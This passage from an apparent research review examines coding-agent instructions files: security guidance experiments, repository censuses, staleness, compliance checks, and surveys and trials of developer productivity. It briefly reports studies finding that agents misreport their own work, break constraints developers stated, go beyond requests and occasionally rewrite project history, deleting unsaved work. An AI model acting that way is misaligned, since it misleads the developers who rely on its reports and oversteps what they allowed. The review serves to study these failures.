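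### What specific security guidance adds and what it costs

Guidance can make code more secure and still produce fewer usable programs. Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of guidance with Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Guidance | Working code | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first lists the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

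Even naming the weakness for the agent added only about six secure solutions out of 186, which could be due to chance. When the agent listed likely weaknesses itself, it named an average of 7.2 types per task, although there was usually only one, and it still often missed the right one. Its working solutions were more often secure when its list included the actual weakness. The model tested is now old. Every condition also included some security guidance, so the experiment does not show the effect of the general reminder alone.

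Farinha tested a more practical kind of guidance on newer models. He wrote a manual of security requirements, and a program selected those that seemed relevant to each task without knowing what the exploits would test. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed all the security tests on 44.1% of 59 short Python tasks without the requirements and on 78.0% with them. On log injection, for example, in which an attacker slips false entries into a program's log, the agent went from passing none of the nine tests to passing all nine.

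That result fits the idea of coherence debt. The model could already prevent log injection, but nothing in its context indicated that the task called for it. A line of security guidance can therefore help even when it gives the model no new technique.

The share of tasks on which the agent passed every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%, however. Tasks that passed both kinds of test rose from 12 to 18, which was not statistically significant. On BaxBench, where Farinha ran 28 applications under each condition, the loss was as large as the gain. The runs used Opus 4.5 without a harness and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, with two Python web frameworks:

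| Guidance | Opus 4.5, FastAPI: working / also secure | Claude Code, FastAPI: working / also secure | Claude Code, Flask: working / also secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 / 17 | 23 / 16 | 24 / 18 |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 / 18 | 18 / 15 | 19 / 16 |
| Weaknesses named | 27 / 23 | 22 / 20 | 18 / 15 |

Farinha emphasises that 86% of the working applications from Opus 4.5 were secure with his requirements, compared with 65% without guidance. But the number of applications that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18. The percentage rose mostly because fewer applications worked. Naming the weaknesses did better in two of the three runs and worse in the third, but with one attempt per application, differences of two or three applications are weak evidence.

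Many of the failures occurred because the code was stricter than the tests allowed. Six of Opus 4.5's applications failed only when the requirements were included. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Another would not start with the short secret key the benchmark supplied. Two more rejected requests over details the specification had left open, and the other two contained real errors. Codex CLI had failed Dhuri's tests because of similar strictness.

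Whether such strictness is a fault depends on the project. The longer passwords might suit a new shop but could lock out an old shop's existing customers, and the model cannot determine which applies from a general security manual. Stating the actual limit in the guidance and using the same limit in the tests would remove much of the conflict. Farinha found that his requirements nearly matched the oracle in the Claude Code runs when he substituted more realistic test values, but he chose that analysis after seeing the results and was testing his own manual.

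### Security defaults and instructions files

A project's framework, the ready-made foundation on which an application is built, can provide some security without any written guidance. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application in two projects, without specifying the security choices. The results of 33 exploit tests depended mostly on the framework. A framework that handles passwords or file uploads safely by default leaves the agent fewer chances to make a mistake, much as a good example in the existing code does. The study covered only 12 sessions, too few to establish how large this effect is in general.

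There is less evidence on security rules in an instructions file. Sun and colleagues added their reminders to the task itself. The same reminders might work similarly in an instructions file, which is usually also sent as a user message. But a reminder beside the request may have more effect than one line among hundreds. Dhuri put his rules in a file, but the agents wrote no bugs of the kind he checked for, with or without it, so his experiment could not show an improvement. A survey cited in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) found security-related content in only 14.8% of 2,303 instructions files.

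## What public repositories show about instructions files

Experimenters choose which instructions are false and which tasks involve them. In ordinary work, how often agents encounter a false instruction depends on what teams write and how well they maintain it. Much of the evidence for public projects is on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, because it stores each saved change (a commit) with its date and author.

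### How many projects have instructions files

*The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files on GitHub in late November 2026. Of these, 719,000 were in the top-level folder of a repository, so each belongs to a different project. The others were in subfolders, where a single large project can have dozens. In August 2025 the format's website gave a total of just over 20,000, so the number grew about 70-fold in 15 months.

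Sharma also found 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files, and slightly more repositories had a CLAUDE.md at the root than an AGENTS.md. A year earlier, CLAUDE.md was much more common than AGENTS.md. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports about 110,000 CLAUDE.md files and 37,500 AGENTS.md files in October 2025.

These totals include many small personal projects. Zarzycki's census was limited to 22,854 popular, active repositories, each with at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from other users) and a change in the previous 90 days. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the root in October 2026. The share was 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars.

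Sharma followed the 100 most-starred repositories and found that the number with any instructions file rose from 47 in September 2026 to 52 in November. The Linux kernel was one of the projects that added an AGENTS.md. OpenAI, by contrast, deleted the root AGENTS.md and all other local guidance for agents from its Codex agent's repository at the end of September.

### What the files contain

Zarzycki used language models to divide the files into 341,852 statements and label each one. He treated a project's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as a single text, since one often just points to the other. The median text had 818 words, and a tenth of projects had more than 3,000. Nearly all the texts contained at least one rule. Rules about code conventions appeared in 74.4% of projects, and rules about building and delivering the software in 72.6%. The most common specific requirement, found in 49.7% of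 projects, was that the agent verify its work before declaring it done.

The percentages for topics are approximate. When Zarzycki labelled 60 statements himself, his labels for the broad subject matched the models' labels less than half the time. His labels for whether a statement was a rule or a description matched theirs in 82% to 83% of cases.

Of the instructions, 74.0% gave no reason, which could make outdated ones harder to recognise. Suppose the web shop's file said to store prices in cents "because all our currencies have two decimal places". A developer adding the Kuwaiti dinar, which has three, would have a good chance of noticing that the instruction no longer held. Without the reason, the developer could more easily miss the problem. It is still unknown whether giving reasons also changes what agents do.

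Only 14.5% of the 2,303 files in the 2025 study *Agent READMEs* contained security content, according to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (the 14.8% cited earlier is for the same files). Implementation details appeared in 69.9% and architecture in 67.7%. Most teams that use these files therefore don't use them to give the kind of security reminder that helped in experiments.

Teams put much more effort into describing where things are. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) studied 3,346 open-source projects whose instructions files name the project's folders or files. The median project named nine. Only 521 of the projects named any in the README, the introductory file written for people. The ETH Zurich trial found that such overviews did not help agents reach the right files sooner, so much of this effort may bring little benefit, at least in projects with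 other documentation.

### How often teams change the files

Most teams seem to write their instructions files and then forget them. Xu and Wu report that in 441 company repositories, nobody had modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files after first committing them. They take the figure from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied private repositories from 27 companies.

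The 73.8% figure is a share of files, not repositories. Only 217 of the 441 repositories had any confirmed AI configuration, and the figure probably describes the 196 repositories whose histories the researchers reconstructed. It covers packaged commands, definitions of specialised agents and other settings as well as instructions files, so a team could revise its AGENTS.md every week and still have a dozen other configuration files that nobody had changed since the first commit.

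Other studies give lower figures. They include *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), which covers AI configuration in general, and *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026), which compares four formats of instructions file:

| Source | Files | Share with no later change |
|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration of all kinds in private company repositories | 73.8% |
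| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | 6,145 AI configuration files | 58.5% |
| *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* | Instructions files in four formats | About 40% (a single modification event) |
| Ghimire and Damian | 3,602 instructions files in open-source projects | 38% |
| Zarzycki | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, taken together, in popular projects | 18.2% |

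Much of the variation probably comes from which projects and files the researchers chose. Zarzycki's projects were popular and active, and he counted a project as maintained if either file had changed. Age matters too, since a file written last month may not have needed changes yet. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, 66.5% of the configuration files were less than six months old, compared with 22.5% of the files that control automatic builds and tests.

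The number of edits to a file is a poor guide to its accuracy. The outdated lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied had all stayed in place through later edits to their files. Most edits add text. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that *Agent READMEs* found frequent small additions, and *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* also found that additions outnumber deletions. A file can therefore grow steadily while no one rereads its oldest lines.

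### How often the files are wrong

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) used a tool built for checking READMEs to search instructions files for outdated lines. The tool collects the names of functions, files and other parts of the code that an instructions file mentions, and flags any that were in the code when the team first committed the instructions file but no longer are. In a random sample of 356 repositories, 23.0% had at least one flagged name.

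Only 1.27% of the 18,048 names were flagged, and the median affected repository had one. The tool checked about 50 names per repository, so even a low rate of outdated names affects many projects. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names and judged 32 outdated, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. The tool also missed any name a team added after the first version of its file. Treude and Baltes therefore call the 23.0% a "feasibility signal" for this kind of checking, not a precise estimate.

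Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in instructions files. They could not find 5.3% of them in the project, but many of those were examples or files that the software creates when it runs. After reviewing a sample by hand, they estimated that 2.2% of all mentions were real errors, similar to the 3.5% they estimated for READMEs. Slightly more than half of these errors had been wrong from the start. Some named a folder that the team had planned but never created, and others seemed to be invented.

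The researchers also followed 44,732 mentions that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months, and 2.6% became outdated. Teams fixed 61% of these, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The unfixed ones had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. Teams fixed 73% of outdated paths in AGENTS.md files but only 43% in GitHub Copilot's instructions files.

The longer a false line stays in an instructions file, the more sessions load it, and experiments cannot measure how long such lines last. Xu and Wu give two dated examples from large projects. For 13 days after Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a guidance file for agents still listed version 18 and included an instruction to skip the newer patterns. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the Codex repository contained an instruction to update a document that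 no longer existed. A busy project can run hundreds of sessions in two or three weeks.

Both surveys mostly measured wrong paths, the kind of error that does the least lasting harm, since an agent usually discovers the mistake when it tries to use the path. Neither could check an ordinary convention, such as how the web shop stores prices. Ghimire and Damian came closest by checking dependency rules, which specify which parts of a project may use which other parts or outside libraries. They turned 184 such rules from 115 projects into automatic checks and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day somebody wrote the rule. Nearly all of those 33 were still broken at the end of the study.

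In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instructions file. Many of the rules seem to describe how the team wanted the code to change. One rule banned a library of interface components because the team was "actively removing it". The code used the library in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 at the end of the study. Another rule banned a standard Go library in business code that already used it in 107 places, and that number did not change.

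These are real unfinished migrations in which Xu and Wu's corrective sentence would mislead an agent. Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

### Edits written by agents

Agents increasingly help write the instructions that later agents receive. Sharma examined the edit history of instructions files in the 52 most-starred repositories that had them. He counted an edit as AI-written if an agent's own account made it or if its message named an AI as co-author. He excluded one project that accounted for a quarter of these edits. In the remaining projects, AI-written edits made up 6% of all edits in the last quarter of 2025, 8% to 12% in each of the next three quarters, and 22% in October and November 2026. In Zarzycki's much larger census, 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched instructions files were similarly marked as AI-written.

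The true shares are probably higher, because many agents leave no mark on a commit. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found about 2.7 million commits with Anthropic's co-author address and only 305 with Codex's. They also found 2.1 million matches for the kind of branch name (a label for a separate line of work) that Codex uses, so people were using Codex despite the low count. Some projects also forbid these marks. In Zarzycki's census, 7.5% of the projects with rules on commit messages prohibited crediting an AI. Part of the increase that Sharma found could therefore come from changes in which tools people use and how those tools mark commits.

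A mark also doesn't show who decided what the file should say. A developer may have dictated the new line, or the agent may have inferred it from the code. Inference is riskier, because a mistaken inference in AGENTS.md becomes an instruction to the next agent. So far there is little sign that this makes the files less accurate. Ghimire and Damian could not find 4.9% of the paths named in files that an agent had visibly helped to create, compared with 5.5% in the others. They did not make the same comparison for rules.

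### Checking instructions against real commits

Whether agents obey the files in ordinary work is harder to measure. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 public repositories. They matched each commit to the version of the instructions file that was in force at the time and then worked in four steps:

1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. The researchers kept the 6,552 that the model judged to be explicit, to call for a concrete action and to leave evidence in the commit.
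2. For each instruction, a second model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits. One commit in each pair followed the instruction and the other broke it.
3. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on most of them. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions.
4. They ran each script on the real commits that changed a relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had at least one such commit.

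For example, if an instruction required method names in the style of `getPrice`, its script would search the changed files for method names that didn't follow that style.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never, leaving only 8.3% in between. Voria and colleagues warn that a team cannot judge its whole instructions file by checking a few rules.

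Small samples explain some of the split. The median instruction had only three applicable commits, and the 540 instructions with exactly one could only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% still had one of those two scores.

Faulty scripts could produce the same pattern, and requiring more commits would not fix that. When one of the researchers reviewed 94 accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3%) correctly checked their instruction. The most common fault was treating an example in the file as the requirement itself. If the web shop's file mentioned `test_cart.py` to illustrate how to name test files, such a script might require that exact name and fail every commit. Other scripts were too lenient. Of all the accepted scripts, 62.3% reported compliance when a commit contained nothing for them to check. The researchers excluded commits without a relevant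 type of file, but a script for a Python testing rule would still run on a commit that changed only unrelated Python code. A script with either fault tends to give the same result every time, so faulty scripts may explain why agents appeared to "always" or "never" follow some instructions.

The scripts also checked whole files, not just the lines the agent had changed, so an agent that edited one function correctly could fail because of an old violation elsewhere in the file.

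Average compliance differed between kinds of instruction and between agents:

| Group | Instructions checked | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the project | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |
| **Agent** | | |
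| GitHub Copilot | 1,137 | 66.0% |
| Claude Code | 799 | 52.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 117 | 51.2% |

Only two of these differences remained statistically significant when the researchers required at least three or five commits per instruction. Agents followed instructions on implementation details more often than those on testing, and Copilot followed instructions more often than Claude Code. The projects that used Copilot had different instructions, languages and code from those that used Claude Code, so the second result doesn't show that Copilot is better at following instructions.

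The study also excludes instructions that leave no evidence in a commit. An agent can produce exactly the same change whether or not it runs the tests before finishing. Verifying work before declaring it done, the most common specific requirement in Zarzycki's census, largely leaves no such evidence. Commits also don't show whether an agent followed a rule less as a session went on, an effect McMillan found in his experiment.

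Ghimire and Damian compared agents' and people's compliance, though only with dependency rules. They examined 7,480 commits that changed code covered by such a rule. New violations appeared in 5 of the 1,728 commits with signs of an agent's help (0.29%) and in 9 of the others (0.16%). These rates are far lower than the failure rates in the study by Voria and colleagues, partly because most commits give no occasion to break a particular dependency rule.

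The lost interception reading predicts a difference in this direction, but 14 violations are too few to establish one. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 54,000 commits. Some of the commits they attributed to people may contain unmarked work by agents, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### What developers object to in real sessions

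Records of conversations with agents reveal some of what commits hide. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model searched them for episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's work or corrected it, and found 16,118. When two people checked a sample of 200, they judged 93% to be genuine. Some episodes had more than one label:

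| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem or the state of the project | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% |

Developers objected to broken constraints about twice as often as to faulty code. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. One developer wanted a small database change to allow one column to be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. The researchers judged each episode against the developer's messages, but did not measure how many of the broken constraints were also in an instructions file.

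Poor guidance explains only some of the episodes. The model attributed 15.4% of all episodes to a vague or incomplete request, and 44.1% of those in which the agent misread what the developer wanted. It attributed 36.5% of all episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and better wording might not have prevented many of those. The labels for causes are less reliable than those in the table. They matched human experts' labels 72% of the time, compared with 84% for labels of what the agent did. The model could not determine a cause for more than a quarter of episodes.

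The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, but this may be only because other problems declined faster. The sessions also come from developers who chose to publish them, and this kind of evidence goes out of date quickly. *SWE-chat* (2026), one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, grew from 205 repositories in April 2026 to 707 in September. Between those releases, the share of agents' code that survived into the developers' commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%.

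Problems tended to continue from one session to the next. After a session with a problem, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Malformed commands were the most persistent. When two consecutive sessions both had problems, malformed commands were about four times as likely as usual to appear in the second if they had appeared in the first. The repetition reading predicts this, since a wrong path or command in an instructions file would mislead the agent in each new session. But a difficult project or a demanding developer would also produce objections in session after session.

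In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Tang and colleagues point out that developers were watching and stepped in before problems spread. Their method counts only the problems that a developer mentioned, so it does not measure how many went unnoticed.

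### Why these records cannot establish cause

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also reanalysed data on 518 open-source repositories that had adopted coding agents, comparing code quality in those with and without AI configuration. Where agents were the project's first AI tool, cognitive complexity (a measure of how hard code is to follow) rose by 53% in repositories without committed configuration and by 27% in those with some. Warnings from programs that scan code for likely problems rose 1.7 times as much in the first group as in the second.

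This result is consistent with good guidance leading to better code, and it concerns a side of quality that hidden tests miss. But a team that writes an AGENTS.md may also review changes more carefully, and its code might have stayed simpler without the file. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raise this possibility, along with differences in the models that teams used, and present the result as a hypothesis to test. They grouped projects by kind of configuration without judging its accuracy, so even if the files did cause the difference, the result would not show that better files lead to better code.

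An agent's mistakes can also shape its instructions file. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* found that teams tend to update Copilot's instructions after an agent has failed. In a survey by Cai and colleagues, cited by Ghimire and Damian, developers likewise said they changed their rules mainly to correct AI errors. A project may have a long list of prohibitions because its agents did badly, so a simple comparison between projects could make the prohibitions look harmful.

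High compliance is similarly hard to interpret, because Voria and colleagues could not observe what an agent would have done without the instruction. Huang and colleagues found that models comply more often with rules that match their usual behaviour, so many of the instructions that agents always followed may have described what they would have done anyway.

Comparing a project before and after a rule change removes some of these difficulties. Cai and colleagues did this for 160 rule updates and found that the affected code followed the rules more often afterwards. But a team that has just written a rule is also likely to look for violations in review and to mention the rule in its requests. To separate the effect of the file from that of the team's attention, a project would have to randomly give each session the old or new version, without telling reviewers which one it used.

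## Surveys, field trials and case reports from engineering teams

Repository records cannot separate the effect of an instructions file from that of a team's other habits, but researchers can ask about those habits in a survey. The best-known survey comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that has studied software teams for more than a decade. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, sum up its main finding as "AI doesn't fix a team; it amplifies what's already there." This finding is broader than the claim that context affects the code agents write, because "what's already there" includes a team's management, tools and working habits as well as its written guidance.

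### The DORA survey

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a June and July 2025 survey of 4,867 people and on interviews of about 90 minutes each with another 78 software professionals. Nine in ten survey respondents used AI at work, but 61% had never used it in an "agent mode", in which it works in the background and may change code without direct oversight. The results therefore mostly describe chatbots and code completion rather than coding agents.

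The researchers measured AI adoption by asking respondents how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. They then compared people in similar circumstances who differed in adoption. Heavier adopters rated their own effectiveness, their code quality and their team's performance higher, and their teams delivered changes faster. Heavier and lighter adopters reported about the same levels of burnout and friction (obstacles to their work). Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that there was an improvement, though not a huge one.

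Heavier adopters also reported more instability. DORA measures this by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that teams make only to fix a problem users have run into. Because both are shares, a team does not score worse just by releasing more often. The researchers suspect that instability rises partly because AI produces larger batches of code, which are harder to review. The lost interception reading would also predict more instability, but the survey did not trace any failure to a mistaken assumption, let alone one that a programmer would have caught.

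Heavier AI adoption was associated with slower delivery in DORA's 2024 survey and with faster delivery a year later. The researchers think people, organisations and tools had adapted, but they say the survey cannot explain why some results improved while instability did not.

### Practices that go with a larger benefit

To find out when AI helps most, the researchers drew up 15 candidate practices from the interviews, expert opinion and earlier DORA research. They looked for an interaction, meaning that the association between AI adoption and an outcome depends on how strong a practice is. In simplified form, the model is:

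**outcome = a + b × adoption + c × practice + d × adoption × practice**

If *d* is positive, AI adoption goes with a larger benefit in organisations where the practice is stronger. Seven practices showed such an interaction for at least one outcome:

| Practice | What changes where the practice is stronger |
|---|---|
| A clear, well-communicated position on AI use | AI goes with larger gains in individual effectiveness and organisational performance, and with less friction |
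| Good, accessible and unified internal data | Larger gain in organisational performance |
| AI tools with access to internal information | Larger gains in individual effectiveness and code quality |
| Frequent commits and use of rollbacks (undoing changes) | Larger gain in individual effectiveness with frequent commits, and in team performance with rollbacks |
| Working in small batches | Larger gain in product performance and less friction, but a smaller gain in individual effectiveness |
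| A focus on users | Larger gain in team performance |
| Good shared internal platforms | Larger gain in organisational performance, but more friction |

AI can benefit weak organisations even when the interaction is positive. Suppose a practice scores 1 in strong organisations and −1 in weak ones, and take invented values of *b* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.05. The association with AI adoption is then 0.15 in strong organisations and 0.05 in weak ones, so both benefit. AI would harm the weak ones only if *d* were larger than *b*.

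DORA reports that pattern for only one of the seven practices. Among teams with little focus on their users, those that adopted AI more heavily performed worse. Where one of the other practices was weak, the benefit of AI was generally small or too uncertain to establish. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence that AI magnifies strengths than that it magnifies the "dysfunctions of struggling" organisations, as the executive summary puts it. The main sign of harm is the increase in instability, but this appeared across the whole sample, and the researchers don't list any of the seven practices as reducing it.

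Of the survey's measures, access to internal information comes closest to measuring the quality of an agent's context. The researchers asked whether respondents' AI tools could use company information, whether the answers drew on it, and how often respondents put it into prompts or used AI to retrieve it. The link with code quality fits the sensitivity reading. But these questions measure how much information the AI gets, not whether it is true. A company whose tools read hundreds of outdated pages could score as high as one whose pages are all correct. Respondents rated the quality of their internal data separately, and the researchers found that higher-quality data strengthened the association between AI and organisational performance. They report no similar result for code quality.

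### Why the correlations do not establish amplification

The executive summary describes the seven practices as "proven to amplify" the benefits of AI. In a later footnote, however, the researchers explain that they now speak of comparisons instead of effects because they do not want to give "false assurances" that they understand the causes.

The footnote is more reliable. The researchers drew a diagram of what they thought caused what and adjusted for factors such as a respondent's role and the organisation's resources, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. An unusually good technical lead, for example, may improve a team's documentation, its use of AI and its code.

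Cause could also run in the opposite direction. The adoption score includes trust in AI's output, and people tend to trust a tool that has worked for them, so getting good code from AI tends to raise a developer's score. It also gives the developer more reason to connect the tool to the company's information, which could make that access look like the cause of the good code.

The outcomes are mostly opinions too. The same person reported using AI, judged the state of the organisation and rated the code's quality, so someone who was generally happy at work might rate all three highly. Nobody ran the code or checked the documentation against it.

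DORA found most respondents through blog posts, emails, social media and word of mouth, and people who follow DORA may already believe in the practices it recommends. It also used a recruited panel to reach groups that these channels tend to miss. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of four overlapping sets of questions, so some results rest on fewer than 4,867 answers. They used cautious statistical assumptions to limit false positives, which are more likely when testing 15 practices against many outcomes. The evidence would be stronger if a second survey found the same seven practices.

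DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) repeats the statement about amplification almost word for word and adds a way to calculate the financial return on AI. According to InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026), it is a follow-up to the 2025 study. Its repetition of the claim should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

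A newer survey by the software company Atlassian shows how much such answers can change. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed less friction than before AI. The tools are unlikely to have become so much less useful while the models improved. Developers may have raised their expectations, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. In either case, reported time savings are a poor measure of actual savings.

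### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured time savings directly in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects, where they had worked for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and divided larger jobs into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

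In one trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterward they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. This gap is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

The researchers considered many possible causes of the slowdown and counted unwritten knowledge about the repositories among the likely ones. The developers knew things about their projects that nobody had documented, and they reported that the AI failed to take this knowledge into account. In Mohammadi and colleagues' terms, the tasks had a high coherence debt for the AI and a low one for the developers.

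The trial did not test that explanation, though it fits the sensitivity reading well. The researchers varied whether developers could use AI, not what information the AI had about the project. Other likely causes included the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and the developers' overoptimism about when AI would help. Their long experience would also have made them fast without AI, whatever the quality of the AI's context. To isolate the effect of unwritten knowledge, the researchers would have had to write some of it down and give it to the AI for a random half of the AI-assisted tasks.

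The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. It occurred when people who knew their code exceptionally well used early-2025 models, and current agents can finish many tasks that were far beyond those models.

### Why the follow-up gave no reliable figure

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the data gave "an unreliable signal" of how much AI speeds up work. METR reported that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that others took part but held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

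Both choices make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and not change the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, to be sure of having AI for them, the measured saving is zero.

Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. A developer who works on three two-hour tasks simultaneously could finish all three in two hours. If the researchers timed each task separately, they would miss most of the time saved.

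An outside analysis of the data supports the concern about missing tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI, so hindsight cannot explain the difference. If the tasks they withheld were mostly ones they expected AI to shorten substantially, the 6% estimate is too low. TFD also estimated a 25% speedup for the developer who gained most, though the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

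METR said after the follow-up that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). Some posts online claimed that the follow-up had found an 18% productivity boost, but *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) points out that METR did not draw that conclusion.

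METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have considered worth the time. For example, AI might cut the time to build a dashboard from a day to an hour, but the dashboard may be worth little. These figures are again people's own estimates, and the developers in the first trial were wrong about even the direction of the effect.

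The evidence therefore suggests that AI now makes experienced developers faster, but METR's trials don't reliably show how much. They also reveal little about the effect of the quality of guidance, because they only compared working with AI to working without it. A trial comparing two versions of an instructions file would avoid the worst of METR's recruitment problem, since developers who refuse to give up AI for half their tasks might not object to being given either version.

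### Accounts from companies and a large rewrite

First-hand accounts can describe the guidance a team supplied in more detail than a survey can. Gene Kim, a researcher who has long written about software teams, includes two accounts from large companies in his foreword to the DORA report.

The more than 3,000 developers at the travel company Booking.com adopted AI coding tools unevenly, and managers decided that they needed training. After developers learned to give the tools more explicit instructions and more effective context, merge requests (also called pull requests) rose by up to 30%, and job satisfaction increased.

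This account is the most relevant to the sensitivity reading, because Booking.com changed what developers told the AI. But "up to" 30% describes the best result, not the typical one, and a count of merge requests does not measure their quality. The training may also have worked by persuading more developers to use the tools. The company could have separated these effects by training a random half of its teams first and comparing the defects in their code as well as their output.

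At Adidas, how much teams benefited from AI depended on how their software was built. Teams working on loosely coupled systems, which they could change without disturbing other parts of the company's software, got quick feedback on their changes and reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%. Teams whose work was tightly tied to the company's central planning software got slower feedback and saw little or no benefit.

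Quick feedback could help an agent as automatic checks did in the experiments, by exposing a false assumption before more code depends on it. A loosely coupled system could also help, because the agent needs to know less about the rest of the company's software. The Adidas account cannot show which mattered, or whether the teams with newer systems were simply more enthusiastic about AI.

By contrast, one person DORA interviewed said that many of their clients could not use AI effectively because their data was "spread out all across the company" with no standard way of storing it. An instructions file would not solve that problem quickly, because somebody would first have to find and organise the information.

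Kim took the Booking.com and Adidas accounts from a book in which he and a co-author recommend this way of working. A company whose training achieved nothing would have had less reason to tell them about it, and they would have had less reason to print it. Such accounts can suggest what to test, but a collection of them would show mostly successes even if such efforts usually failed.

Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines, so Claude translated nearly 49,000 lines a day on average. One person can't read that much code closely, so the result had to depend heavily on checks other than the engineer's reading.

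A translation of this kind is unusually well suited to an agent. The old program determines what the new one must do, down to details that no one would think to put in a written request, and developers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. But in most projects, the team has to decide how a new feature should behave, and the answer may exist only in somebody's head. The rewrite shows how much an agent can do when nearly all the facts it needs are available. Nobody repeated the work with worse guidance, so it is unclear how much the engineer's guidance contributed to the success.

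Sumner also had more reason than most developers to publish a success with Claude, since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. Teams rarely write articles about attempts they abandon after a week. Because we do not know how many teams have tried something similar, we cannot estimate from the Bun rewrite how often such projects succeed.

### A false statement about a test

The agents in these accounts had apparently been given true information, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which a basic statement about the agent's surroundings was false and people outside the company bore some of the consequences.

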